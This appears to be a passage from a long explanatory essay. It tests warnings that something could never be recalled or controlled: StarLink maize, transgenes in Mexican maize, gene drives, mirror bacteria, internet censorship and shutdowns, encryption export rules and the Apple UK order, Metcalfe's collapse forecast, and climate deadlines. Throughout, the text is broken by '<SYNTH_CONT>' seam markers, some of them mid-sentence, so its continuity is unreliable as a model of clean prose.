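StarLink was a maize that made its own insecticide, a protein called Cry9C. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed farmers to grow it only for animal feed and industrial uses, because the EPA could not rule out that Cry9C causes allergies. In September 2000 a laboratory hired by environmental campaigners found StarLink in taco shells.

The University of Hawaii's agricultural college, CTAHR, reports that StarLink was about 0.5% of that year's crop but may have affected as much as half of the harvest. Both figures can be true because grain stores mix deliveries from many farms. If 0.5% of farms grew StarLink and a store took in grain from n randomly chosen farms, the chance that it received any StarLink is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which reaches one half at about 138 farms.

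Food companies recalled hundreds of products, and Palevitz, writing in *The Scientist*, put the clean-up bill for Aventis, the company behind StarLink, at 1 billion dollars. Aventis withdrew the seed and bought back harvests, and mills began testing yellow maize. By 2007 they had run more than 4 million tests on 4 billion bushels, according to an EPA release carried by SeedQuest (2007). Mills last had a verified positive in 2003. The EPA (2008) estimated that the most Cry9C a person was likely to eat in a day fell from 57 micrograms in 2000 to 0.007 in 2006, a fall of about eight-thousandfold. That ratio is approximate because the first figure is an upper bound and the second a high-end estimate, but the fall would still be large after any plausible correction.

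For StarLink, m was close to zero. Farmers buy fresh hybrid maize seed each year, and maize can't survive in the wild because it needs people to scatter its kernels. Once the company stopped selling the seed, the gene had almost no way to spread. Recovery took about three years if measured to the last verified positive, or up to ten if measured to 2010, when the testing programme stopped. About 50 people said that the maize had made them ill, but the EPA found no scientific evidence linking it to allergic reactions, and the proven harm was financial.

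### Maize in Oaxaca

Farmers in the mountains of Oaxaca, in southern Mexico, grow landraces, traditional varieties of maize that they maintain by saving and swapping seed. Mexico, where maize was first domesticated, stopped issuing permits to plant engineered maize in 1998. Quist and Chapela (2001), in *Transgenic DNA Introgressed into Traditional Maize Landraces in Oaxaca, Mexico*, still reported finding engineered DNA in landraces. They also claimed that the inserted DNA had scattered through the genome. Critics attacked the methods, especially those behind the second claim, and in 2002 the journal *Nature* said that the evidence had not justified publication. But most of the critics accepted that some engineered DNA could have been present.

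Ortiz-García, Ezcurra and colleagues (2005), in *Absence of detectable transgenes in local landraces of maize in Oaxaca, Mexico*, went back to the region in 2003 and 2004. They screened 153,746 seeds for two pieces of DNA, at least one of which was in every commercial engineered maize, and found neither. The result is less decisive than the number of seeds suggests, because the seeds came from only 870 plants in 125 fields, and seeds from the same cob share a mother, so they are not independent samples. If engineered genes were present in 1% of fields and a test always found them there, the chance of missing them in 125 randomly chosen fields would be 0.99¹²⁵, or about 28%. At 3% of fields, it would be about 2%. The survey is therefore good evidence against widespread contamination, but weak evidence against a few pockets of it.

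Later studies did find evidence of engineered genes in some Mexican maize. *Transgenes in Mexican maize* (Pineyro-Nelson, van Heerwaarden and colleagues, 2009) confirmed engineered DNA in three of 23 localities sampled in 2001, and again in two of those in 2004. *Dispersal of Transgenes through Maize Seed Systems in Mexico* (Dyer, Serratos-Hernández and colleagues, 2009) tested seed from a much wider area for the proteins that engineered genes produce. It found one insecticidal protein in 3.1% of samples and a herbicide-resistance protein in 1.8%, mostly in the south-east.

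None of this settles whether the genes can be removed. A positive result in the same village three years later could mean that the gene persisted, or that somebody planted imported grain again. *Gene flow from transgenic maize to landraces in Mexico* gives one reason the gene might have become rarer in Oaxaca: DICONSA, a state agency that supplies food to rural shops, had stopped importing grain by 2003. If imported grain was the main source of the gene, ending imports could reverse its spread. But if farmers were unknowingly saving and exchanging engineered seed, m would be around 1, and the gene could last indefinitely at a low level. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to follow the same seed lots for several years after imports ended.

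The surveys tested for genes and did not measure damage to yields or diversity. Many Mexican farmers and campaigners considered the presence of the genes an injury in itself and demanded "decontamination". In their view, irreversible spread is irreversible harm, even if yields do not fall.

| Case | Did people reverse the spread? | What harm followed? |
|---|---|---|
| Creeping bentgrass | No, after more than ten years of searching and spraying | A nuisance along canals; later effects unknown |
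| StarLink maize | Yes, almost entirely, within three to ten years | Large costs; no proven illness |
| Engineered genes in Mexican landraces | Undecided | None measured; to some farmers, the presence of the genes |

Chargaff's warning that released organisms could not be recalled was correct for the grass but not for the crop. He might have objected that neither was a new form of life, but he never said what would count as one.

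### Genes that spread by design

Bentgrass escaped by accident, whereas a gene drive is a piece of DNA that biologists design to spread through a wild population. A parent ordinarily passes a given copy of a gene to half of its offspring, but according to GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026), more than 90% can inherit a gene drive. In the cells that produce eggs and sperm, the most common kind of drive cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap. An animal that inherited one copy therefore passes the drive to nearly all of its eggs or sperm.

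A short calculation shows why a small release could be enough. Let q be the drive's share of all copies of the gene, and c the share of ordinary copies that it converts in animals carrying one of each. If the drive does its carriers no harm and they mate at random, the share in the next generation is:

q′ = q[1 + c(1 − q)]

An ordinary gene does not copy itself onto the partner chromosome (c = 0), so its frequency q stays the same. With c = 0.9, 95% of the offspring of a parent with one copy of the drive inherit it, and the drive's frequency almost doubles each generation while it is rare. Starting from one copy in a thousand, it passes 45% in ten generations and 99% in fourteen. Mosquitoes can go through fourteen generations in little more than a year.

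The drive can spread even if its carriers leave fewer offspring. If the reduction is a fraction s, a rare drive still spreads as long as (1 + c)(1 − s) is above 1. For c = 0.9, that allows a reduction of up to 47%. A drive could therefore wipe out the population carrying it, which is why modellers warned that a drive released in even a small field trial might spread beyond it.

Experiments in cages have supported part of this prediction. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London reported on a gene drive that makes female malaria mosquitoes sterile if they inherit two copies. It reached every mosquito in two cages within 7 to 11 generations, and both populations died out. Larger indoor cages, built to allow more natural behaviour, gave the same result within a year. Earlier drives had done worse because mutations appeared that they could not cut, and the insects carrying those mutations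 took over.

Cages are too small to rule out such resistance in the wild. If one mosquito in a million carries a resistant mutation, a cage of 600 would almost certainly contain none, while a region with a billion mosquitoes would contain about a thousand. A drive could therefore fail in the field after succeeding in every cage. That failure would not be a recall, because evolution would stop the drive from spreading at a time nobody chose, and altered genes might remain.

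Biologists have also designed drives that do not spread indefinitely, so whether a released drive can be recalled may depend on its design. A daisy-chain drive has several parts, each of which boosts the inheritance of only the next. Nothing boosts the first part, so it gradually disappears, and the others follow in turn. A threshold drive spreads only when its carriers make up more than a certain share of the population, so people could in principle eliminate it by releasing enough ordinary insects to push the share below that level. The simplest design is a self-limiting gene without any drive, which kills the daughters that inherit it but not the sons. In a stable population, the number of males carrying it roughly halves each generation once releases stop, so about one in a thousand remains after ten generations.

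Self-limiting insects are the closest to ordinary use. In October 2026 the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine announced a study in Djibouti, where the government's programme uses self-limiting mosquitoes (LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti*). Scientists in Tanzania have built a mosquito with a gene drive, according to GeneBites, but gene-drive mosquitoes were still in laboratories in late 2026. SciDev.Net's *Malaria control* (2026) describes the research as nearing Africa and raises the question of who should control it. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* argues that governments need more evidence to weigh the risks.

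Irreversible spread may be the benefit of a gene drive. A drive that ended malaria transmission could save hundreds of thousands of lives a year, and one that faded after two seasons would save fewer. Waiting for more certainty also has irreversible consequences, because people die of malaria during the delay.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite form of all these molecules. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to in ten to thirty years.

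On 12 December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to any effort to create mirror bacteria, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. Some of them had once hoped to make such cells. They published an article in *Science* and a 299-page technical report. They reasoned that because immune systems recognise invaders partly by shape, defences that evolved against ordinary bacteria might respond poorly to mirror ones. The viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria might also be unable to attack them. The scientists wrote that they could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections" in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, as quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*.

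This warning is conditional and carefully hedged. "We cannot rule out" describes what the authors know, and someone could refute it by finding a reason to rule the scenario out. One proposed reason is that mirror bacteria would starve, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* explains the authors' reply that a population with few predators might grow even on scarce food. Both points are reasonable, and the disagreement is about quantities that researchers could measure.

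Other critics accept the danger but object to how far restrictions might reach. Single mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and they could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" about the organisms themselves. The remaining dispute is over how many steps before a living cell research should stop.

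Governments have begun to act, mostly by restricting funding. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, bars federal funding for a list of dangerous experiments, and a footnote adds the "creation of mirror organisms" to the list. According to the policy, stopping privately funded work would take a new law. The Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that no government had banned the research by statute as of September 2026 and that scientists are divided over a ban at this stage. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had suggested starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, much as Berg and colleagues did in 1974.

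The comparison with 1974 offers limited reassurance. Berg and colleagues were writing about experiments that several laboratories were already planning, and tests on a feeble strain could show within a few years that most of the work was safe. The scientists who warned about mirror life do not believe that anyone is now trying to make the organism, so a pause would disrupt much less research. But they have no harmless mirror strain to test. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts prevention first and treats countermeasures as "constrained contingencies".

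### When the test is the release

To fully test a warning that an organism could never be recalled, researchers would have to release the organism and try to recall it, which would cause the disaster if the warning is right. But such a warning usually depends on several claims, and researchers can test some of them separately.

Safe experiments can come close to disproving a warning like the 2024 one about mirror bacteria, but they can't prove it. For that scenario to happen, the bacteria would have to find enough food, evade immune defences, evade predators and spread from place to place. Suppose, using invented figures, that each condition independently has an 80% chance of being met. The chance that all four are met is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If an experiment cut the chance of one condition to 5%, the chance of the whole scenario would fall below 3%. If experiments instead raised three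 to near certainty, the chance of the scenario would still be no more than 80%, because the fourth would remain untested.

Several of these experiments need no mirror organism. Immunologists can expose cells in a dish to individual mirror proteins, which cannot multiply, and measure the response. Ecologists can measure the amount of nutrients in soil, seawater and blood that both ordinary and mirror life could use. For gene drives, researchers can use cages to test inheritance and population collapse, and release self-limiting insects to learn how far mosquitoes travel. But even a harmless experiment can make mirror bacteria easier to build, so researchers have to consider that risk for each one.

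A long record of harmless releases is evidence of safety only if the next organism resembles the earlier ones. After 1,000 harmless releases of similar organisms, the risk from each is probably below about 0.3%, since at any higher risk the chance of seeing no accident would have been less than 5%. Decades of safe work with K-12 provide that sort of evidence about the next K-12 experiment but almost none about mirror bacteria, whose danger would come from a feature that no earlier organism had.

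The scientists who gave the 2024 warning could make more of it testable without building mirror bacteria. They could predict, for example, that in tests completed by 2030, human immune cells will respond less than a tenth as strongly to mirror proteins as to the ordinary versions. If the two responses were nearly equal, one of the main reasons for fearing mirror bacteria would be gone.

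## Did the internet escape control, as its early observers said?

Files spread even more easily than bentgrass, because anyone with a computer can copy one at almost no cost. In the 1990s many engineers and activists concluded that governments could not control the internet or recall what people put on it. Most of them were pleased, unlike the alarmed critics in Thierer's history of technology panics, but their claim can be judged in the same way as a warning.

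### Routing around censorship

In *First Nation in Cyberspace*, a December 1993 *Time* article, Elmer-Dewitt wrote of the internet that "you couldn't destroy it if you tried". The network cuts each message into packets, which can travel by different paths, and computers resend any that go missing. The article quoted John Gilmore, a programmer and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online: "The Net interprets censorship as damage and routes around it."

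According to O'Toole's *Quote* (2021), the remark had already appeared in a book that September. The book's author later said that Gilmore had denied being the source, but Gilmore claimed the remark as his own in an interview, Giganews' *John Gilmore* (2007). He said he had first made it about Usenet, a system of discussion groups in which computers passed articles to one another. If a computer had three incoming feeds and the operator of one censored an article, the article would still arrive through the other two.

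Having several feeds helps an article get past censorship only if the feeds are independent. If each feed has a 50% chance of dropping the article, the chance that all of them drop it is 12.5% with three independent feeds and about 0.1% with ten. But if all ten feeds pass through one gateway and a censor there removes the article, nobody beyond the gateway gets it.

John Perry Barlow, another founder of the EFF, made a bolder claim on 8 February 1996, the day President Clinton signed a law against indecent material online. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, Barlow (1996) told governments that they had no "methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear". He accused seven countries, including China and the United States, of putting up guard posts at the borders of cyberspace. He wrote that these might keep out liberty "for a small time" but would not work in a world that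 would soon be full of digital media.

Four years later Clinton himself said something similar while urging Congress to normalise trade with China. In *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies* (Clinton, 2000), he said the number of internet addresses in China had grown from 2 million to 9 million in a year. He wished the Chinese government good luck with its crackdown on the internet, which he compared to trying "to nail Jell-O to the wall".

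None of the three gave a date, but "a small time" cannot mean decades, and Clinton plainly meant that China's crackdown would fail. Both predictions would be wrong if for twenty years China kept most of its people away from the foreign sites it objected to.

### China's filter

China built the kind of gateway that Gilmore's remark leaves out. Wu, Zohaib and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Wall Behind A Wall* how devices at the country's borders inspect traffic going in and out. When someone asks for the address of a forbidden site, a device can send back a false one. If the person's computer already has the right address, the device can read the site's name at the start of the connection and send both ends a forged signal to close it.

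In July 2024, researchers sent test connections abroad from several Chinese cities, using the names of 10,000 popular sites. The national filter blocked about 479, or 4.8%. In longer tests, which covered as many as 227 million names, it blocked 741,542, or about 0.3%, according to Radio Free Asia's *Regional Chinese censorship more aggressive than national Great Firewall* (2025). The filter therefore lets most of the web through and concentrates on sites that people are likely to visit, such as Google. Henan province has added its own filter, which blocked 4.2 million names over the same period.

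The filter has also lasted. The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) lists China's block on Google, Facebook, YouTube and other services as lasting 2,556 days by the end of 2025. That figure understates the block's length because the count began in 2019, and China has blocked Facebook since 2009.

People in China do get around the filter, as admirers of Gilmore's remark can point out. To test how much difference this makes, Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, followed about 1,400 university students in Beijing between 2015 and 2017 and gave two thirds of them free tools for reaching the uncensored internet. Fewer than 5% of those who got the tools without further encouragement used them to read foreign news, according to a Stanford University summary, SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes,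 and Behaviors?*

Other students also received newsletters about foreign sites and took news quizzes for small prizes. Their reading of the *New York Times* in Chinese rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading foreign news after the prizes stopped. The students' lack of interest could therefore be changed, but it was enough to make the filter effective. Using a simple model, Chen and Yang concluded that Chinese censorship could survive even if many citizens gained uncensored access, because few would seek out sensitive news and those who did would pass on little of it.

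China has not stopped every determined reader from reaching blocked material, but it largely controls what most people see. Barlow and Clinton expected liberty to spread through whole societies, so their predictions were wrong about China. Barlow did better in the United States, where the Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules in 1997. But he had predicted that governments would be unable to enforce such rules, not that a court would strike them down.

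### Switching it off

Governments can also cut the connection altogether. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) counts a record 313 deliberate shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024. Its count includes blocks on single platforms as well as blackouts. The Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* lists only 916 over seven years, about 131 a year, so the total depends heavily on what the compilers count and how much proof they require.

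In the Internet Society's data, 70.8% of shutdowns lasted a day or less, and some governments impose them just to stop cheating in school exams. But the median block on a particular service that was still in force had already lasted more than 900 days. A total blackout hurts banks, hospitals and the government itself, so it is much harder to maintain than a block on one messaging service.

Iran has tried to avoid that trade-off. It cut off most of its population for about 88 days from February 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked it, according to *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, the yearly survey by the research group Freedom House (Vesteinsson, 2026). By May, providers were selling access to the global internet at five times the normal price to customers who agreed to surveillance. The Internet Society still described the shutdown as ongoing in August. It is hard to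 say when a shutdown ends if some people can buy access and others can't.

Governments have found ways to control the internet at every layer, from the cables to the people who use it. Freedom House's separate country report, Freedom House's *China*, describes what can happen to users. None of the controls is complete:

| Layer | An example of control | An example of its limits | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
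| Cables and satellites | Kyrgyzstan made all providers send foreign traffic through one state company | When Thailand cut off service to part of Myanmar, scam compounds there used satellite internet and generators | Vesteinsson; Rosson and Anthonio |
| Providers | Russia told them which approved services to keep running during shutdowns | In May 2026 people found that even approved sites failed | Vesteinsson |
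| Platforms | Authorities blocked communication platforms 94 times in 40 countries in 2025 | Nepal lifted a ban on 26 platforms after four days and deadly protests | Rosson and Anthonio |
| Users | Six Chinese activists got 3 to 12 years in prison for organising an opposition party, mostly online | In one survey, 85% of Australian under-16s still used social media after a ban | Freedom House; Vesteinsson |

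Authorities in seven countries shut down satellite internet, which had looked like a way around the cables, 14 times in 2025, up from four in 2024. They did so mostly by confiscating dishes, arresting their owners or demanding permits. Barlow had allowed for this in his declaration, writing that people would go on consenting to governments' "rule over our bodies".

The platforms became easier to control as they grew. In 1993 Elmer-Dewitt quoted the publisher Tim O'Reilly, who feared that a consortium would take over the internet and turn it into one giant commercial service. That did not quite happen, but a few companies now carry much of the world's conversation, so a government can affect millions of people by pressuring one company. The limit in Nepal was political, since the government was able to impose the ban but the prime minister resigned within days of lifting it.

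### Encryption that nobody could recall

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In March 1993 Eric Hughes, who had helped start the Cypherpunks mailing list with Gilmore, wrote in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* that "software can't be destroyed" and that nobody can shut down a widely dispersed system. A government could have proved him wrong by making a published encryption program impossible to get.

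The United States tried to control the export of strong encryption. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and a private key, which alone can unlock it. No company holds the private key, so the police can't order a company to hand it over. PGP soon spread abroad, although American law then classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. Officials investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Supporters also published the source code as printed books, which the export rules did not cover, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned one version back into a computer.

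Free programs descended from PGP are still available, so the claim about copies has proved correct. Anyone in Paris could find PGP, but most people used whatever encryption came with their browser. For much of the 1990s, American companies could easily export only products with keys of up to 40 bits, so Netscape sold a browser with strong encryption at home and one with weak encryption abroad. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. A machine that could try every 40-bit key in one second would need about ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit key.

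The Clipper chip, announced in April 1993, was an attempt to control the use of encryption inside the United States. It would encrypt telephone calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that a user could defeat investigators' access. Each call carried a data field that let investigators identify the chip and recover that call's key, but only a 16-bit checksum protected the field. By trying about 65,000 random values, a user could find a false field that the receiving chip would accept. Few people bought phones with the chip, and the government gave up on it.

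In January 2000 the United States let companies export most consumer encryption of any strength after a technical review. This does not prove that control had become impossible. Butler's letter about machines made a similar mistake when it treated people's unwillingness to destroy machines as proof that they had lost control of them. American companies were losing foreign sales, and a federal appeals court had ruled in 1999 that the export rules violated free speech. The government may have decided that the limits were no longer worth keeping, even though they still worked on browsers.

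### Apple and the British order

In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to create a way to read encrypted data that customers around the world had stored on its iCloud service, according to press reports quoted in *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK* (Tsai, 2026). It used a law that lets ministers require companies to change their services to help investigators (Schneier, 2026, *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order*). Apple normally keeps the keys to much of this data and can hand the data over in response to a legal demand, but with an optional feature called Advanced Data Protection, only the customer's own devices hold those keys.

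Apple refused to build a way in. It stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain, so the police could again get most of their iCloud data with a legal order. Apple said that it "cannot disable ADP automatically" for existing users, who would have to turn it off themselves within a set period to keep their accounts. Although Apple could not undo the encryption remotely, it could refuse to store the encrypted files.

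On 19 November 2026 a British tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple such an order. The judges remarked that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). The tribunal has not yet considered whether the order is lawful. The parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027, and as of late November customers outside Britain could still turn the feature on (*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, 2026).

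Opponents of such orders say that they weaken security for ordinary people, while careful criminals can encrypt a file with free software before uploading it. Supporters can answer that most criminals are not careful and use whatever their phone provides. Both may be right, because opponents are describing the most determined users and supporters are describing typical ones. Whether encryption has escaped government control therefore depends on whether the government needs to read everyone's data or only most people's.

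In the United States the dispute has moved to Congress. On 4 December, Mullin (2026) warned on behalf of the EFF, in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote*, that a defence bill might include the STOP CSAM Act, a measure against child sexual abuse material. The EFF says the Act threatens anyone who uses encrypted messaging. If the Act passes, encryption programs will still be on millions of computers, but companies may become less willing to build them into their products.

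### The man who ate his column

The best-worded of these early claims was that the internet would break down. In December 1995 Bob Metcalfe, co-inventor of the Ethernet standard for connecting computers, wrote in the trade magazine *InfoWorld* that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse". He thought traffic was growing faster than the network could handle, and promised to eat his words if he was wrong.

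Metcalfe's forecast specified a system, an outcome and a year, and he published it under his own name where thousands of engineers would read it. But "collapse" was vague enough that people could have argued for years over whether a bad outage counted. He later proposed measuring outages in "gigalapses", each equal to a billion lost hours of use. When America Online, then the largest American online service, failed for 19 hours in August 1996, it had about six million subscribers. Even if all of them had wanted to be online the whole time, they would have lost 114 million hours, about a ninth of a gigalapse.

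The internet was still running and growing at the end of 1996. At a conference in April 1997, Metcalfe first brought out a large cake decorated to look like his column. The audience objected, so he put the printed column in a blender with some liquid and ate the pulp. He conceded, though he could have claimed that his warning had prompted providers to add capacity just in time, which would have been hard to disprove. The warning was wrong, and hardly anyone disputes that.

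The collapse Metcalfe forecast for 1996 would not have been irreversible, since engineers could have repaired the network. To claim a point of no return, he would also have had to predict how long recovery would take, for example that providers would need more than a year to restore normal service. Readers could then have checked for the collapse at the end of 1996 and for the recovery a year later.

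### Zero privacy

In January 1999 Scott McNealy, the head of the computer company Sun Microsystems, told reporters, "You have zero privacy anyway. Get over it." He was claiming that privacy had already passed the point of no return, and advising people not to try to get it back.

European governments tried anyway. They already had a data protection law, and in 2014 the European Union's highest court ruled under it for Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard who objected that a Google search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property to pay debts. The court held that people can have such links removed from searches for their names if the information is no longer relevant and the public has no strong interest in it. Google has since removed millions of links. A stricter law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect in 2018. It lets people demand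 that companies delete their personal data in many circumstances, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover for serious violations.

These laws do not show that McNealy was wrong, because a new privacy law could equally be a sign that privacy survives or that it was under threat. Somebody who agrees with him can point out that companies now collect far more personal data than they did in 1999, while a critic can point to rights that people did not have then. Taken literally, "zero" was false when he said it, since most people still kept some things private. If he meant it loosely, the claim cannot be tested, because he did not specify what kind of information or which place he meant, or how little privacy would count as none. The verdict is therefore "uncheckable".

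If McNealy had predicted that by 2015 no European would be able to force a search engine to drop a true statement about them, the 2014 ruling would have proved him wrong. But it would not have disproved the narrower claim that nobody can make the world forget a published fact. The newspaper kept its notices online, and because the case carries Costeja González's name, far more people know about his debts than read about them in 1998.

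### Recalling copies and restricting use

Recalling a file is hard because every copy must be destroyed. Suppose that 1,000 people have a file and that a government has a 99% chance of destroying each copy. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000, and any surviving copy can be used to replace the rest. Restricting use is easier. If 900 of those people depend on one company's service to use the file, a single order to that company can stop all 900 from using it without destroying any copies.

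Whether partial control is enough depends on the harm. One copy of a stolen password can empty a bank account, so cutting the number of copies by 90% may achieve nothing. Encryption hinders the police mainly when millions of people use it by default, so restricting large companies can restore much of the police's access. Anyone who warns that something cannot be recalled from the internet should therefore say whether the harm requires one copy or many users. The same applies to warnings about published AI model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model.

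The way people get music has changed greatly, even though free copies of songs survive. Barlow still stood by his declaration twenty years later, and the fight over copyright was perhaps his strongest example, according to Wired's *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence*. American courts forced the file-sharing service Napster to close in 2001, but its users kept their files and moved to other programs. Record companies never got those copies back, but they later recovered much of their business when streaming services made it easier to pay for a song than to look for a free copy.

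## Which climate deadlines and tipping-point claims could be checked?

People who warn about the climate usually allow ten or twenty years, whereas Metcalfe gave the internet one year to collapse. Many of their dates are political deadlines, the last dates by which people must act to meet a target they have chosen, such as keeping warming below 1.5°C. These deadlines move when people choose a different target or find a faster way to meet it. Other warnings concern physical thresholds, amounts of warming beyond which part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, would keep changing even if the warming stopped. Scientists can only estimate where these thresholds lie, though their location doesn't depend on anyone's choice.

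### Ten years from 1989

On 29 June 1989, the Associated Press published *U.N. Predicts Disaster if Global Warming Not Checked*, an interview with Noel Brown, who ran the New York office of the UN Environment Programme and was not a climate scientist. The article opened with his warning that rising seas could wipe out entire nations "if the global warming trend is not reversed by the year 2000". It added that governments had ten years to solve the greenhouse effect "before it goes beyond human control".

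People who reject climate science often quote this as a failed prediction that countries would be under water by 2000. Snopes' *Did UN Official Say Nations Would Vanish If Global Warming Not Reversed* (2019) points out that 2000 was the deadline for action, and that the flooding was to come later. The studies behind the story included projections as far ahead as 2100, and none of them mentioned a ten-year window. Their physical forecasts have held up well. The IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 0.66 metres by 2100 under high emissions in its 1990 report, and 0.74 metres in its 2013 report.

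Brown's own words, which Rauch (2020) repeats, were milder than the agency's summary. He said that within ten years "we have an opportunity to start the stabilizing process". To reverse the trend by 2000, the planet would have had to be cooling within eleven years. But starting to stabilise it could have meant little more than signing a treaty, so governments arguably met the deadline when they signed the UN climate convention in 1992.

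On the stricter reading, they missed the deadline, so we can check whether the greenhouse effect then went beyond human control. Since 2000, the amount of future warming has still depended on how much people emit, so the warning was wrong if it meant that nobody could limit warming any more. If it meant that the sea would eventually cover the Maldives whatever anyone did, it is undecided, because the sea responds to warming over centuries.

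### "Before 2012"

In November 2007 the IPCC released the last part of its fourth assessment in Valencia. Its chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, told reporters, "If there's no action before 2012, that's too late", according to *U.N. Chief Seeks More Climate Change Leadership* (2007), a New York Times story. This too was a deadline for action, and he probably chose 2012 because the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that limited rich countries' emissions, was due to expire that year. His warning can't be checked because he did not say what it would be too late for or how much action would be enough.

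The panel itself was more definite, and said the world had to reverse the growth of emissions by 2015 to prevent serious disruption. Three weeks later, more than 200 scientists at a conference in Bali said emissions must peak within 10 to 15 years to keep warming below 2°C, as Salon (2007) reported. Within a month, the public had heard deadlines of 2012, 2015 and sometime between 2017 and 2022.

Emissions kept growing through all of these dates. In 2025 they reached the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to the UNEP report reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Yet UNEP still describes a path that keeps warming below 2°C. Missing the earlier dates made the necessary cuts steeper, perhaps too steep for any government to accept, but did not make the target physically unreachable.

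### How 2030 became the end of the world

The twelve-year deadline came from the IPCC's *Global Warming of 1.5 °C* (2018), which forecast that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. The report also found that in models where warming stayed at or near 1.5°C, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reached net zero, with removals balancing remaining emissions, around 2050. Neither finding was a forecast of catastrophe in 2030.

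On the day of publication, the Guardian ran Watts (2018) under the headline *We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN*. The article's first sentence made the narrower claim that the world had a dozen years to keep warming to a maximum of 1.5°C. In January 2019 the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said, "The world is gonna end in 12 years if we ..." (quoted in Future Earth's *What Is To Be Done about Doomsday?* (2019)). She later said nobody should have taken this literally. In March the president of the UN General Assembly, María Fernanda Espinosa Garcés, said the world had eleven years to avert catastrophe and spoke of "the last generation that can prevent irreparable damage" (UN Climate Change's *General Assembly High-Level Meeting Urges Climate Ambition* (2019)).

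In *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric*, Allen (2019) asked protesters to stop using this rhetoric. Myles Allen was the IPCC author responsible for the estimate of when warming would reach 1.5°C, and his best estimate was about 2040. Warming would reach that level by 2030 only if it was already 1.2°C and rising by 0.25°C per decade, which he considered possible but not likely. Even then, he wrote, the extra quarter of a degree would not feel like Armageddon to most people. He also wrote that the world did not have twelve years in which to act, because emissions had to start falling immediately.

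Allen described a missed deadline as a debt, which, unlike "too late", puts a price on the delay. Each year without cuts adds about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that someone may later have to remove from the air. At £200 a tonne, removing it would cost £8 trillion for each year of delay, about what the world then spent on energy in a year.

Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, traced how scientists and politicians had turned "dangerous" warming into a temperature, the temperature into a carbon budget, and the budget into a date:

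years left = remaining carbon budget / yearly emissions

In 2018 the IPCC estimated that the world could emit another 420 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have a two-in-three chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Emissions were about 42 billion tonnes a year, so this budget would last about ten years at that rate, or twenty if emissions were halved immediately. The budget would stop shrinking if emissions reached net zero, and would grow if people removed more carbon dioxide than they emitted. Asayama and colleagues feared that politicians facing a tight deadline would extend it, for example by allowing temperatures to exceed the target temporarily.

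UNEP made that change in October 2026. It announced that the chance to hold warming to 1.5°C with "no or limited" overshoot "has been lost", and began measuring emissions against a new scenario in which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100, with about an even chance of success. Countries' pledges for 2035 fall 16 billion tonnes short of the new benchmark, compared with 25 billion under the old one. UNEP said openly that it had changed the benchmark. The new path would still require emissions to fall 45% between 2025 and 2035, while the new national pledges, if fully delivered, would cut them by 11–15%.

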